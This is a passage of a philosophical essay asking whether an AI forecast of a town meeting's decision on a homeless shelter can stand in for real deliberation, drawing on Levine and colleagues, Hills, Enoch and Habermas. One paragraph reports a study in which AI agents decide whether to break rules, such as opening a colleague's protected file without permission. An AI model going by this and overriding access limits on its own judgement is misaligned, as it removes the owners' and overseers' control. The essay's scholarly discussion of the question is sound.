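expected product of the gains − cost of the method.

Suppose that, given the system's information, the neighbours are equally likely to worry more about noise or about traffic. A plan that deals with the right worry has a product of 24, and a plan that deals with the wrong one has a product of 8. If the system guesses, the expected product is (24 + 8) ÷ 2 = 16. If it asks, the product is 24, so asking is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 8.

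A perfect forecaster already knows the answer, so asking would take effort without adding anything, and by this formula the council should cancel the meeting. Yet Levine and colleagues also write that actual bargaining becomes especially important in new situations where many parties need a definitive agreement, which describes the shelter quite well. The formula leaves this out because its gains depend on the arrangement and not on who made it. The system could count having a say as one of the gains, but a simulated negotiation would not provide it.

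In their own example, a town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone near a New Year's Eve party has been invited and has agreed to it. An AI system that understood the purpose of the ban would allow an exception. The exception is convincing because the neighbours did agree. If the system had only predicted that they would, a neighbour kept awake by the party could fairly complain that nobody had asked.

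Levine and colleagues tested their idea on 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owned it could not be reached. In half of the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did poorly on these, while models told to simulate a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers but wrote much more text. Models told to choose between the two methods wrote an intermediate amount and still did well.

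However, the researchers worked out the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone, and they instructed the models to look for the same thing when simulating a negotiation. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply the method and save effort, but not that the people involved would have agreed.

The proposal also needs data that ordinary text only partly supplies. Levine and colleagues want examples of people reasoning towards agreements, which could come from philosophers, professional mediators or models. They also want the rules communities live by and the processes that produced them, and suggest taking rules directly from democratic institutions and asking the public about existing or proposed ones. So the method would depend on a supply of real agreements. If towns stopped holding meetings because models could predict the outcomes, the models would have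 fewer and fewer recent meetings to learn from, and nobody could check whether their predictions were still correct.

### Taking somebody's word for it

Residents might lose something else even if the council made the right decision. Suppose a resident opposes the shelter, learns that a reliable model predicts the town would approve it, and concludes that the shelter must be acceptable. This resident has relied on what philosophers call moral testimony, which means believing a moral claim because somebody else says it is true.

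The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that relying on someone else's word is usually a poor way to form moral beliefs, even when the source is reliable. A person can learn from others that something is wrong without understanding why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons, draw the conclusion from them and apply them to similar cases. Hills thought people need this understanding to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. She did not object to using advice to help one's own thinking.

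The difference would show if somebody proposed a drug clinic on the same street the following year. A resident who had understood why the homeless people's need outweighed the noise could consider whether the same was true of the clinic, but a resident who had only accepted the forecast would have to wait for another forecast.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014, arguing that people who ignore a moral judgement they know to be more reliable than their own are more likely to wrong somebody. It seems self-centred to take that risk with other people's interests for the sake of one's own moral understanding. In the town, homeless people would spend the first cold weeks outside while housed residents came to understand the issue better.

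Enoch's argument works only if the source is reliable about what is right, but the model is reliable about what the town will approve. To defer to the model on the moral question, a resident must also believe that the town's discussions usually lead to the right answer. Hills's argument doesn't clearly favour a meeting either, because a person can gain understanding from a good article and may gain none from a meeting where people shout slogans. In Munich, people mostly returned to their original ratings once they were alone, which does not suggest that they had learned lasting reasons.

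A model could explain the reasons too, but it would have to notice which facts matter. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an experiment in which models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral stories, but several did significantly worse than people when the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. This weakness matters because much of what people do at a public meeting is pick out what matters from a mass of detail. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and current ones may do better.

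The council could respond to both Hills and Enoch by issuing a temporary permit for the winter and holding the meeting in spring. Nobody would have to sleep outside while the town decided. But the spring meeting would differ somewhat from the one the model predicted, because residents would have lived next to the shelter for months by then.

### When the agreement itself is bad

So far, the real meeting has been the standard for judging predictions, but a real meeting can itself reach a morally wrong decision. Suppose a neighbouring town would vote 70% against its own shelter out of contempt for homeless people, and a model correctly predicts this. The prediction would be as accurate as the first one, but it would give the council no better reason to refuse the permit. Many lawmakers supported slavery even after hearing the arguments against it. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill,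 who wrote that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in the next.

Talat and colleagues use such cases to argue against averaging people's judgements, but the cases also count against treating a debate's result as correct. Even when a debate goes wrong, though, it has one advantage, because people on the losing side find out who else objected and which arguments failed, so they can organize and try again. If the council just announces that the model predicts 70% opposition, the other 30% may never find out who else is in the minority.

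People may also agree because they are afraid. If the town's largest employer opposes the shelter and the meeting votes by show of hands, some workers will vote against it whatever they think. This is one way pluralistic ignorance arises. A perfect prediction of the vote would include the votes cast out of fear. A model that predicted what the same people would say in a secret ballot could reveal the pressure, and in this situation it might be more useful than the meeting.

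Other people never get to take part. Homeless people may not be registered to vote in the town, and nurses on the night shift cannot come to an evening meeting. Such exclusions violate Habermas's principle, but some critics think it still favours a certain kind of participant. Gaon argues in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"* that Habermas's discourse ethics presupposes an abstract person without particular ties.

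The council could instead ask the model what everyone affected would accept if they could all take part as equals and speak freely. That would be closer to what Habermas and Levine and colleagues care about than a prediction of the real vote. But no such meeting has taken place, so nobody could compare the answer with a result. A model's accuracy can be tested only on real meetings, where some of the people affected are missing and some voters are frightened, and even a perfect record there would not show that it could predict a fair meeting. The council can at least check part of the answer by asking the people who would sleep in the shelter whether the model has described their objections correctly.
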